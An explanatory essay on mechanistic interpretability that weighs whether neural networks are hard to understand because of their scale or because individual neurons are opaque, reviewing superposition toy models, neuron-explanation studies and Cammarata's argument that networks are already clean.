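# Is the obstacle to understanding neural networks their scale or the nature of their components?

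## What the components of a network are, and what would make them hard to understand

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic with a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them step by step until the network's outputs are good. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are networks trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text. An engineer can look up every weight in such a model and every intermediate number it computes, but seeing these numbers is not enough to explain the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (October 2023), researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see.

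Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by taking them apart. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the field's long-term programme at the AI company Anthropic was to decompose models into interpretable components and work out how they interact to support behaviour. This has proved difficult, and researchers disagree about why. Some think each part is simple enough to describe, and the difficulty is mostly that there are so many. Others think even individual parts are hard to understand, because training packs concepts together and spreads computations across many parts. A more pessimistic view is that even understanding every part would not be enough to understand the whole network.

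### The residual stream and the neuron

Nearly all of this argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token alone, and each layer of the network then adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

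$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between token positions, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

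The neurons sit in the MLP blocks. In the older and simpler design, a neuron first multiplies the stream, number by number, with its own list of input weights and adds up the results. The total is large when the stream resembles the pattern in the weights. The neuron then passes this total through a nonlinearity, a fixed function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Finally the neuron multiplies its output vector, a list of numbers that stays fixed once training ends, by the activation, and adds the product to the stream. In symbols, with $x$ for the stream (after a rescaling step) and $\varphi$ for the nonlinearity, one neuron contributes

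$$\varphi(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

and the output of the whole block is the sum of such terms over all its neurons. So a neuron can vary how much it adds, but always along the same line. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a "steering vector" to its stream, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, interpret a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

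Current models mostly use a more elaborate neuron. Yeh (2026), in *SwiGLU*, calls the SwiGLU design a standard choice in many frontier language models. A SwiGLU neuron has two lists of input weights, a gate list $g$ and an "up" list $u$, and multiplies the two readings together:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. It is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, close to zero when $z$ is very negative, and never falls below about −0.28. The gate reading therefore determines whether the neuron can fire strongly, and the up reading determines the sign. With a gate reading of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the up reading is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. With a gate reading of −5, either up reading gives an activation within 0.07 of zero.

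A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, depending on the input, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it. Researchers call the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles and increasingly count them separately, because the formula doesn't require the inputs that activate one pole to be related to those that activate the other. Someone who sorts a gated neuron's activations by size and ignores their sign may well find two unrelated subjects in the list and conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning, even though each pole is consistent on its own.

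### Neurons, directions, circuits and weights

The main reason to begin with neurons, rather than another piece of the network, is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the residual stream, so that each coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, doesn't change the model's outputs if the weights that read and write the stream are rotated to match. But if the inputs to neurons are rotated, the result can change even when the rotation is reversed after the nonlinearity. For example, two ReLU neurons that receive 3 and −3 output 3 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 4.2 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −3. The computation therefore depends on the axes defined by the neurons, which are usually called a privileged basis.

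Arora and colleagues found a practical sign of this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They looked for the smallest set of units that accounted for the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP block's output, where those activations have already been summed. They hypothesize that the privileged basis is the reason. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. For most of the past few years, the field believed that training had not produced this alignment. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of the network, but not a natural unit for human understanding.

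The main alternative is the direction, a fixed combination of many neurons or of many stream coordinates, which researchers treat as one unit. Directions are used to describe features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that projecting the activations onto it shows how strongly the feature is present. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives this as $c_i(x) \approx f_i \cdot a(x)$, where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$, $f_i$ is its direction and $a(x)$ is the vector of activations. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

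This assumption has been useful, but it can fail. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. These results show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength and with the other vectors added to it, so moving from neurons to directions does not by itself provide a unit with a stable meaning. They don't show that the features a model ordinarily uses lack directions, because the vectors were optimised to have these effects.

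Circuits are larger components. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on a particular task, consisting of a small set of nodes and weighted edges that represent the causal influence of one node on another. The nodes may be neurons or learned directions, so researchers have to choose a smaller unit before they can identify a circuit. The circuit may also differ from input to input. To check a circuit, the researchers hold everything outside it at its average value and see whether the model still behaves as it did.

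One can also start from the weights, which, unlike activations, don't change with the input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call weights the most natural global components of a network because a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear. But the units communicate through a stream that has far fewer coordinates than signals to carry, so a large effective weight can link two components that are never active together. Such a link looks like a mechanism but does nothing useful. Some methods therefore try to break the weight matrices into weight components, pieces that each do one thing.

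### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The famous example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is an observation that depends partly on the observer, because somebody has to decide what counts as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and add that seemingly unrelated responses may share a regularity that is visible only once one understands the computation they serve. The number of things a neuron appears to respond to also depends on how strong an activation must be to count as a response. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for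 voyages in general and steam engines.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemanticity occurs. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. A space with many dimensions has room for a great many such directions. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, one feature causes a faint false signal in another, which is called interference. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features, which makes those neurons polysemantic.

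Neurons could look polysemantic even without superposition. There may be no more features than neurons, but the features lie along directions that don't match the neurons. The network may also encode something nonlinearly, an observer may have grouped a neuron's positive and negative activations together, or the neuron may track a single real property that the observer has no word for. If the features are merely misaligned with the neurons, some rotation of the activations would recover all of them, but no rotation can do so if there are more features than dimensions.

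It also matters where the crowding is. Neurons throughout the network write to one shared stream, so the pressure to compress is greater there than among the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a typical well-trained transformer that is using its full capacity to have something like superposition in the stream but none in the neurons. If that is right, we can't use evidence of crowding in the stream to judge whether the neurons are legible, or evidence about the neurons to judge the stream.

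### When a neuron fires, what it adds, and what the model does

Understanding a neuron can mean at least two things: describing the inputs that make it fire, and describing what it contributes when it does. Older work mostly pursued only the first. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show how much the two descriptions can differ. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", though its inputs alone make it look clearly polysemantic. Its activation is negative, so it has this effect by subtracting its output vector. The automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

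Neither description yet predicts what the whole model will do, and an experiment on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives some sense of the gap. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports the results of pushing the model's stream along each neuron's output vector, once in each direction, and asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. But the experiment used only one question, and the pushes were up to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole stream. The replies therefore show what an output vector can do when it overwhelms nearly everything else in the stream, which is weak evidence about what the neuron ordinarily does.

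Yet much of the field originally wanted to predict the behavior of whole networks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a founding 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. This requires predicting what a model will do in untested situations. A catalogue of neurons might help, but having one is not the same as being able to make those predictions.

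### The question stated precisely

If the obstacle is *scale*, then each part has a short, true description of when it fires and what it adds, and the difficulty lies in how many parts and interactions there are. Even a small model like Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 neurons and twice as many poles. About 95 billion pairs of its neurons are in different layers, so the earlier neuron in each pair writes to a stream that the later one reads. Most of those pairs presumably hardly matter, but someone has to find out which ones do.

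The obstacle is the *nature of the components* if a typical component has no short, true description, however long a researcher looks for one. Suppose a neuron fires on French legal terms, on the digit 7 and on the names of birds. If the list ends there, it is a short description of an odd neuron, and understanding the neuron takes only three times the work. If every new batch of text adds another unrelated item, the description never becomes short, and the neuron is opaque by this standard. The standard is more lenient than requiring one concept per neuron. It leaves open *why* the items share a neuron, which Cammarata considers more important because, in a truly knotted network, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the grouping.

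A description can sound convincing without being true. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard interpretability methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To count as true, a description has to predict something its author had not already seen. Tigges and colleagues name three ways neurons could have failed this test. Individual neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, leaving clusters or directions as the meaningful units. The inputs that make a neuron fire most strongly might be too varied for any short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron fires.

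A clean way to separate the views is to imagine that every neuron has its own tireless, competent investigator, so that the number of neurons is no longer a problem. This is less far-fetched now that Tigges and colleagues have AI agents writing and testing neuron descriptions. If scale is the obstacle, the investigators will succeed. Their descriptions will hold up on fresh text, switching off a neuron will have roughly the effect its description implies, and more work will make the descriptions more accurate. If the obstacle is the nature of the components, more work will help very little. Descriptions will keep growing or keep failing, neurons will turn out to be no easier to describe than random mixtures of neurons, and progress will have to wait for a better unit of analysis. If the pessimistic view about wholes is right, the investigators could all succeed, combine their findings, trace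 the connections between their neurons, and still be unable to say what the model will do with a prompt that nobody has run.

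## The case that individual components are opaque by nature

Long before large language models, researchers doubted that single units of a network mean much on their own. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) compared two ways a network might represent things such as chimpanzees and gorillas. In a local representation, each animal has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each animal is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many animals.

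Distributed representations are useful because they let a network generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from all the units that are active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network's output about gorillas shifts in the same direction without further training. The overlap also causes interference, because storing one fact slightly disturbs others. Perpendicular patterns would remove both the interference and the automatic generalisation.

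The network is also harder to understand because no single place holds a pattern that isn't currently active. The connections can recreate it, but each connection helps to store many patterns. Hinton and colleagues warn that people who wire a network by hand, with one unit per concept, may feel that they understand it, but "this understanding can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences.

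The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky discussed how units relate to concepts in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, a chapter in the same collection, edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). (PDP, parallel distributed processing, was the group's name for this kind of network.) Two years later, his *Proper treatment of connectionism* pointed out that training examples specify only a network's inputs and outputs, not the values of the hidden units in between. Any match between a hidden unit and a human concept is a by-product of training.

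A distributed representation can still have legible units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sixteen objects in four shapes and four colours. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each object, such as a red triangle. A network could instead use four units for shape and four for colour, so that a red triangle activates two units, both easy to label. It could also use just four on-off units, which have sixteen possible combinations. Each unit is then on for eight of the sixteen objects and, if the combinations are assigned haphazardly, has no better description than a list of those eight. This code also fails if two objects appear at once. The modern case for opacity is that trained networks partly resemble the four-unit code, and that there is a good reason why training produces this resemblance.

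### Packing features into a toy network

The superposition hypothesis came partly from work on image models, where Olah and colleagues had found a car feature spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. But nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so researchers can't check how the network stores them. Elhage and colleagues therefore built small, artificial networks in which they knew every feature in advance.

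The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$. The network's reading of feature $i$ is therefore

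$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

If two directions are perpendicular, their overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$ is zero and neither feature affects the reading of the other. Otherwise they interfere. Training adjusts $W$ and the bias $b$ to minimise the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importances stand in for the fact that some features help a real model's predictions much more than others.

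In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. When the features were always present, training gave the five most important perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them. It first paired less important features in opposite directions, and at high sparsity all the features shared space. Without the ReLU, the network never made features share space, however rare they were.

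The difference comes from how the ReLU treats interference. For the version without it, the loss behaves roughly like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without a nonlinearity, a feature beyond the number of dimensions always adds at least as much to the second sum as it removes from the first. But a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too.

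### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case is a pentagon, in which five features, A to E, have arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. Every bias is −0.309, which just cancels the overlap between neighbours.

| Features present, at strength 1 | A reads | B reads | C reads | D reads | E reads |
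|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is alone, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two get negative totals, which the ReLU turns into zero. Two numbers are therefore enough to identify any one of five features when it appears alone. When A and C are both present, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU also turns into zero. B, which lies between them, gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, so the network's only positive output is for a feature that isn't present.

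A reading of 0.691 is still too low, and the trained networks correct for this by making their arrows longer. If the arrows are 20 percent longer and the bias is −0.447, a single feature gives a reading of exactly 1, but the A-and-C failure remains.

Whether the pentagon is more accurate than storing only two features depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently present in 5 percent of inputs, always at strength 1, and all five matter equally. A network that stores two features perfectly and outputs the average for the other three has an expected squared error of about 0.14 per input. For the stretched pentagon, it is about 0.03. Any given feature appears in one input in 20, but any given pair appears together in only one in 400, so the pentagon can usually represent a feature without interference from another. If each feature is present half the time,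 features often occur together and the result reverses, with an error of about 1.5 for the pentagon and 0.75 for the network that stores only two features. Elhage and colleagues obtained pentagons by training on five equally important features that were each present 5 percent of the time.

Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up much less than once in a million tokens. As for room, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, for any fixed tolerance. The network also has to read the features back out, which sets a stricter limit. If each feature is present with probability $p$, a result from the theory of compressed sensing suggests that $m$ must be at least of the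 order of

$$n\,p\,\log(1/p)$$

The maximum number of features is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions, but it rises steeply as features become rarer. It is almost seven times higher if features appear in one input in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

### From packed features to unreadable neurons

The compressed layer $h$ has no privileged basis, so these results don't yet concern individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were common. When they were very rare, a pair of neurons represented each feature, and every neuron helped represent several features. That network did not really need the extra ReLU, so they trained another to output the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires one. Its neurons also went from representing one feature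 each to representing several as features became rarer, which suggests that networks can compute on packed features as well as store them.

At intermediate sparsity, clean and mixed neurons appeared side by side. Many neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. A researcher who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would probably see a single concept.

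Packing makes a neuron hard to read even for someone who knows everything it responds to. If the pentagon has one corner pointing straight up, its two right-hand corners have horizontal coordinates of 0.951 and 0.588. The horizontal and vertical axes can be treated as two neurons, leaving aside their nonlinearity. When the horizontal neuron's activation is 0.588, the feature at the lower corner may be present at full strength, or the one at the upper corner at 62 percent. The vertical neuron's activation is needed to tell which. With thousands of neurons and many more features, one activation narrows down the possibilities but does not determine what the network has represented.

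The strongest form of the argument starts from the premise that language has an enormous number of useful features, nearly all of them rare. A network that packs its features therefore predicts text better than an equally large one that doesn't, so training will produce packing. Packing makes neurons polysemantic. Which features share a neuron depends mainly on whether they interfere with each other, and this has little to do with what they mean. French legal terms and the names of birds might share a neuron because they seldom appear together, but the same is true of countless other pairs. The only accurate description of such a neuron is therefore a long list of the features it responds to.

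The groupings of features in neurons can fairly be called largely arbitrary, but not random. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together ended up perpendicular where there was room, and features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that polysemantic neurons will group different features in different models. The groupings have some order, but it depends on which features occur together, which would be hard to see in a list of things that make one neuron fire.

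People who hold this view propose unpacking the network first instead of describing its neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a trained model as a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser network, in which every feature has its own neuron. On this view, the neurons of that imagined network are the components to describe. They call any method that lists all the features a "solution to superposition", and they want one for safety reasons. Someone with a complete list could hope to show that the model lacks a certain kind of mechanism, such as one for deliberate deception. A list of only the few hundred thousand neurons that are easy to read would not support such a claim, because the mechanism might be in the rest.

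The argument is weakest in its step from packing to opacity, because packing makes neurons opaque only if it is tight enough. A network with 100 features in 40 neurons could have only two or three features per neuron, too few to make a neuron opaque. Toy networks don't show how many features share a neuron in a language model, because their designers choose the number of features and how rare they are. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise. The case therefore also needed measurements on real models.

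### Explanations that change with the text

One such measurement, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), is older than the toy model. The paper studied BERT, a language model from Google, by the usual method of finding the sentences that activate a unit most strongly and looking for what they have in common, but it repeated this with several collections of text. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels showed people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each pattern was convincing within its own collection but did not hold in the others.

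Two annotators looked at each set of ten top sentences to see how common this was. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for single units, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. A unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets for random directions, about the same rate as for single units, even though these directions are arbitrary mixtures of units that nobody would expect to mean anything.

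Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges its representations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each collection of sentences fills its own region of the space. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and share a subject, whatever the direction encodes. People's readiness to see patterns adds to the illusion.

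The advice to test an explanation from one kind of text on another has held up well, but the result is much weaker evidence that neurons are opaque than its reputation suggests. The units studied were the 768 coordinates of the final vector that BERT computes at a marker standing for the whole sentence, rather than neurons in an MLP block. Such coordinates do not form a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The researchers suspected that the illusion also occurred in earlier layers but had checked this only informally.

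### Packed neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed the MLP neurons of seven open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. In their method, sparse probing, researchers choose a feature, such as "this text is French", collect labelled examples, and train a simple classifier to detect the feature from the activations of at most $k$ neurons. If $k = 1$ is enough, one neuron tracks the feature well on those examples, but if the classifier needs several, the feature may be spread across neurons.

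The clearest evidence of packing came from early layers, in tests with 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts. For each phrase, the researchers looked for neurons that fired on it but not on either word in other combinations. They found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The usual method of inspecting a neuron's top examples would have missed this, because in a search of ten billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's top 20 were the same fragment of certain German words.

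Gurnee and colleagues also showed how a model might get a clear signal out of such neurons. Three neurons in one layer all fired on "social security". Each also fired on many other things, sometimes more strongly, but these differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. Two-word phrases are ideal for packing because only one of them can end at any given token, so coincidences like that of A and C in the pentagon never happen. In the first quarter of the layers, the neurons also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealised model of packed phrases predicts.

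This is good evidence, and it doesn't depend on mixing up the two poles of a gated neuron, since Pythia's neurons have no gate. But it covers only part of the network. In the middle layers, the same researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to only one kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go. Switching off one neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, the increase on French text was only 0.2 percent.

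Sparse probing could not show what proportion of neurons were monosemantic or polysemantic, because it only finds neurons for features that somebody thought to look for. It also can't easily distinguish a feature packed into several polysemantic neurons from one composed of several monosemantic ones. If a classifier needs three neurons to detect living female footballers, those neurons may each respond to a mix of features, or they may separately represent "living", "female" and "plays football". A few unrelated phrases that activate a neuron are enough to show that it is polysemantic, but showing that it is monosemantic would require ruling out every rare feature in billions of tokens.

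### An attempt to explain every neuron

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) provided the missing count over a whole model by automating the work. The OpenAI researchers used GPT-4, then the company's best model, to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Cammarata, who had the initial idea, has since come to argue that neurons are mostly clean.

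GPT-4 was first given text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activations, and wrote a short explanation of what activates the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the explanation, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation is useless.

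OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) put the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the total. Scores were also worse for larger models. To many people, these results seemed to answer the question, because researchers had finally examined every neuron in a language model and fewer than one in a hundred had a good short description.

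Even high-scoring descriptions did badly when Huang and colleagues audited them. For 300 of the top-scoring neurons, they generated new sentences that fitted each description and searched a large body of text for other strings that activated the neuron. Of the strings that fitted a description, 64 percent activated the neuron, and only half of the strings that activated it fitted the description. Among these neurons, descriptions with higher original scores did no better in the audit.

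The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the score can still be perfect because 2001 will seldom appear in five random excerpts. The research group EleutherAI likewise found that this kind of scoring favours overly broad explanations.

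The audit used a strict standard that counted any activation above zero as firing, so the Titanic neuron in Cammarata's essay would be penalized for each of its weaker responses. Huang and colleagues also swapped single neurons' activations between prompts to see whether the model's answer changed as the explanation implied, and found little or no effect. This is evidence against one neuron carrying the concept alone. But the result would be the same if several fully legible neurons carried it together, so it is evidence that the computation is distributed, not that the neurons are opaque.

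The low scores have several possible causes, some of which OpenAI listed. A neuron may represent many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. The explanations were short and described only the inputs, not the neuron's effect on the output. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans did, and scores rose when it could propose counterexamples and revise its explanations, or when a more capable model wrote them. A low score therefore shows only that one attempt by a 2023 model failed, and a tireless investigator might still succeed.

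Another experiment by Bills and colleagues bears more directly on whether neurons are the wrong unit. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability* that the researchers started from random directions in layer 10 and gradually adjusted them to make them easier to explain. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The same explainer worked on both, so its weakness can't account for the gap. But the procedure optimised the directions for the same score used to judge them, and Huang and colleagues had shown how lenient that score can be. It also searched for a few directions that were easy to explain, whereas the neurons were the complete set that the model uses. The result therefore didn't show that a whole layer could be decomposed into such directions, though it did encourage people to try. Later in 2023, when Anthropic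 reported that human raters found learned features much easier to interpret than the neurons of a small model, most of the field took it as confirmation.

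## The case that networks are many simple parts

Nick Cammarata helped make that view standard. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which introduced superposition through a circuit in an image model, and he started the OpenAI project that scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In October 2026 he rejected the conclusion he had drawn from both in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He fairly calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis, since much of its support consists of worked examples and preliminary counts.

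Cammarata disagrees with the superposition hypothesis about what training does when neurons run short. As he describes the older view, a network groups related things together while it has room, then starts putting unrelated things in the same neuron because they don't interfere with each other. He thinks networks only ever group related things. In his view, the neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things were cases where grouping had gone wrong in badly designed networks, or where researchers had looked at it with poor tools.

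Much of the field's work depends on which view is right. Early researchers studied neurons and circuits directly. The neurons seemed too tangled to interpret, so researchers turned to training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few learned features. If the neurons are not tangled after all, researchers can go back to studying the network itself, and the remaining obstacle is mostly scale.

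### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

The neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. To find out what such a neuron detected, researchers used feature visualization, in which an algorithm starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. *Zoom In* ruled out the possibility that the neuron was detecting some feature shared by cats and cars, because the synthesised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

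Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology site, lists other things that activate it, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped sprays from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels push it the other way. (InceptionV1 has ReLU neurons, so round shapes lower the total that enters the ReLU but can't make the activation negative.)

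On this account, the whiskers came from the visualization method. ImageNet, the photo collection used to train InceptionV1, contains many cats and dogs, and an algorithm that only has to increase a neuron's activation can take a shortcut by adding fur. Cammarata's newer method keeps the algorithm close to the way real photographs activate the neuron.

Cat faces and car fronts fit both readings, so the foxes and fireboats are better evidence. Someone who believed the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted them. But V shapes are common in photographs, and a person looking for one will usually find it. A better test would use a bare V outline and a cat with a round face. If the neuron detects V shapes, the outline should activate it strongly and the cat should not.

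The other example matters more because *Zoom In* used it to introduce superposition as something networks do. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from their wheels, windows and bodies. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, interpreted this as a way of storing the signal. Cars and dogs seldom fill the same part of a photograph, so the network could store the car as a pattern across dog neurons until a later layer recovered it, much as the pentagon stores five features in two numbers.

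Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, so storing it would serve no purpose. According to 雷峰网, his team used AI agents to trace the circuit and switch off parts of it. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. The neurons looked like dog detectors because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars (about 120 of its 1,000 standard categories are dog breeds), which biased the visualization algorithm towards dogs. A car seen from the front activates these neurons for the same reason a dog does, and the signal then goes to both the car and dog circuits.

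Later car neurons do use these dog neurons, but the two readings differ on what information the dog neurons provide. If the circuit is storage, a later neuron can detect a car only from a particular combination of the dog neurons' activations. On the new reading, the dog neurons indicate only that something faces forward, and the information that it is a car comes from elsewhere. Because InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer, that information must come through other neurons in the same layer. A complete refutation of the storage reading would have to identify those neurons.

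Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit *Zoom In* showed and the only one he ever saw. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia come close, since adding up three mixed neurons gives a clean signal, but the researchers did the adding themselves. Showing that a later neuron in Pythia also adds them up would establish a second circuit of this kind.

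### Retraining the image model

Even if both rereadings are right, they only remove two pieces of evidence for packing. To argue that networks are clean, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1. Its last layer had been the worst, and he and his colleagues could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. After what he calls ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the improved design as ConvNeXt, a newer type of image network, with a similar number of parameters.

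One of the changes was to add residual connections. In InceptionV1, each layer's output replaces its input, but a layer with a residual connection adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. Without these connections, information reaches a late layer only through the neurons of every earlier layer, so those neurons have to relay old information as well as compute something new. This may be part of what Cammarata means when he says architectural problems made the later layers "overflow".

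The jump from almost none to nearly all exaggerates the effect of the architecture, because the tools had also improved. 雷峰网 reports that the original InceptionV1 became much more legible when Cammarata examined it with the new tools. But better tools can't be the whole explanation, since the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. ConvNeXt also differs from InceptionV1 in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which differences matter.

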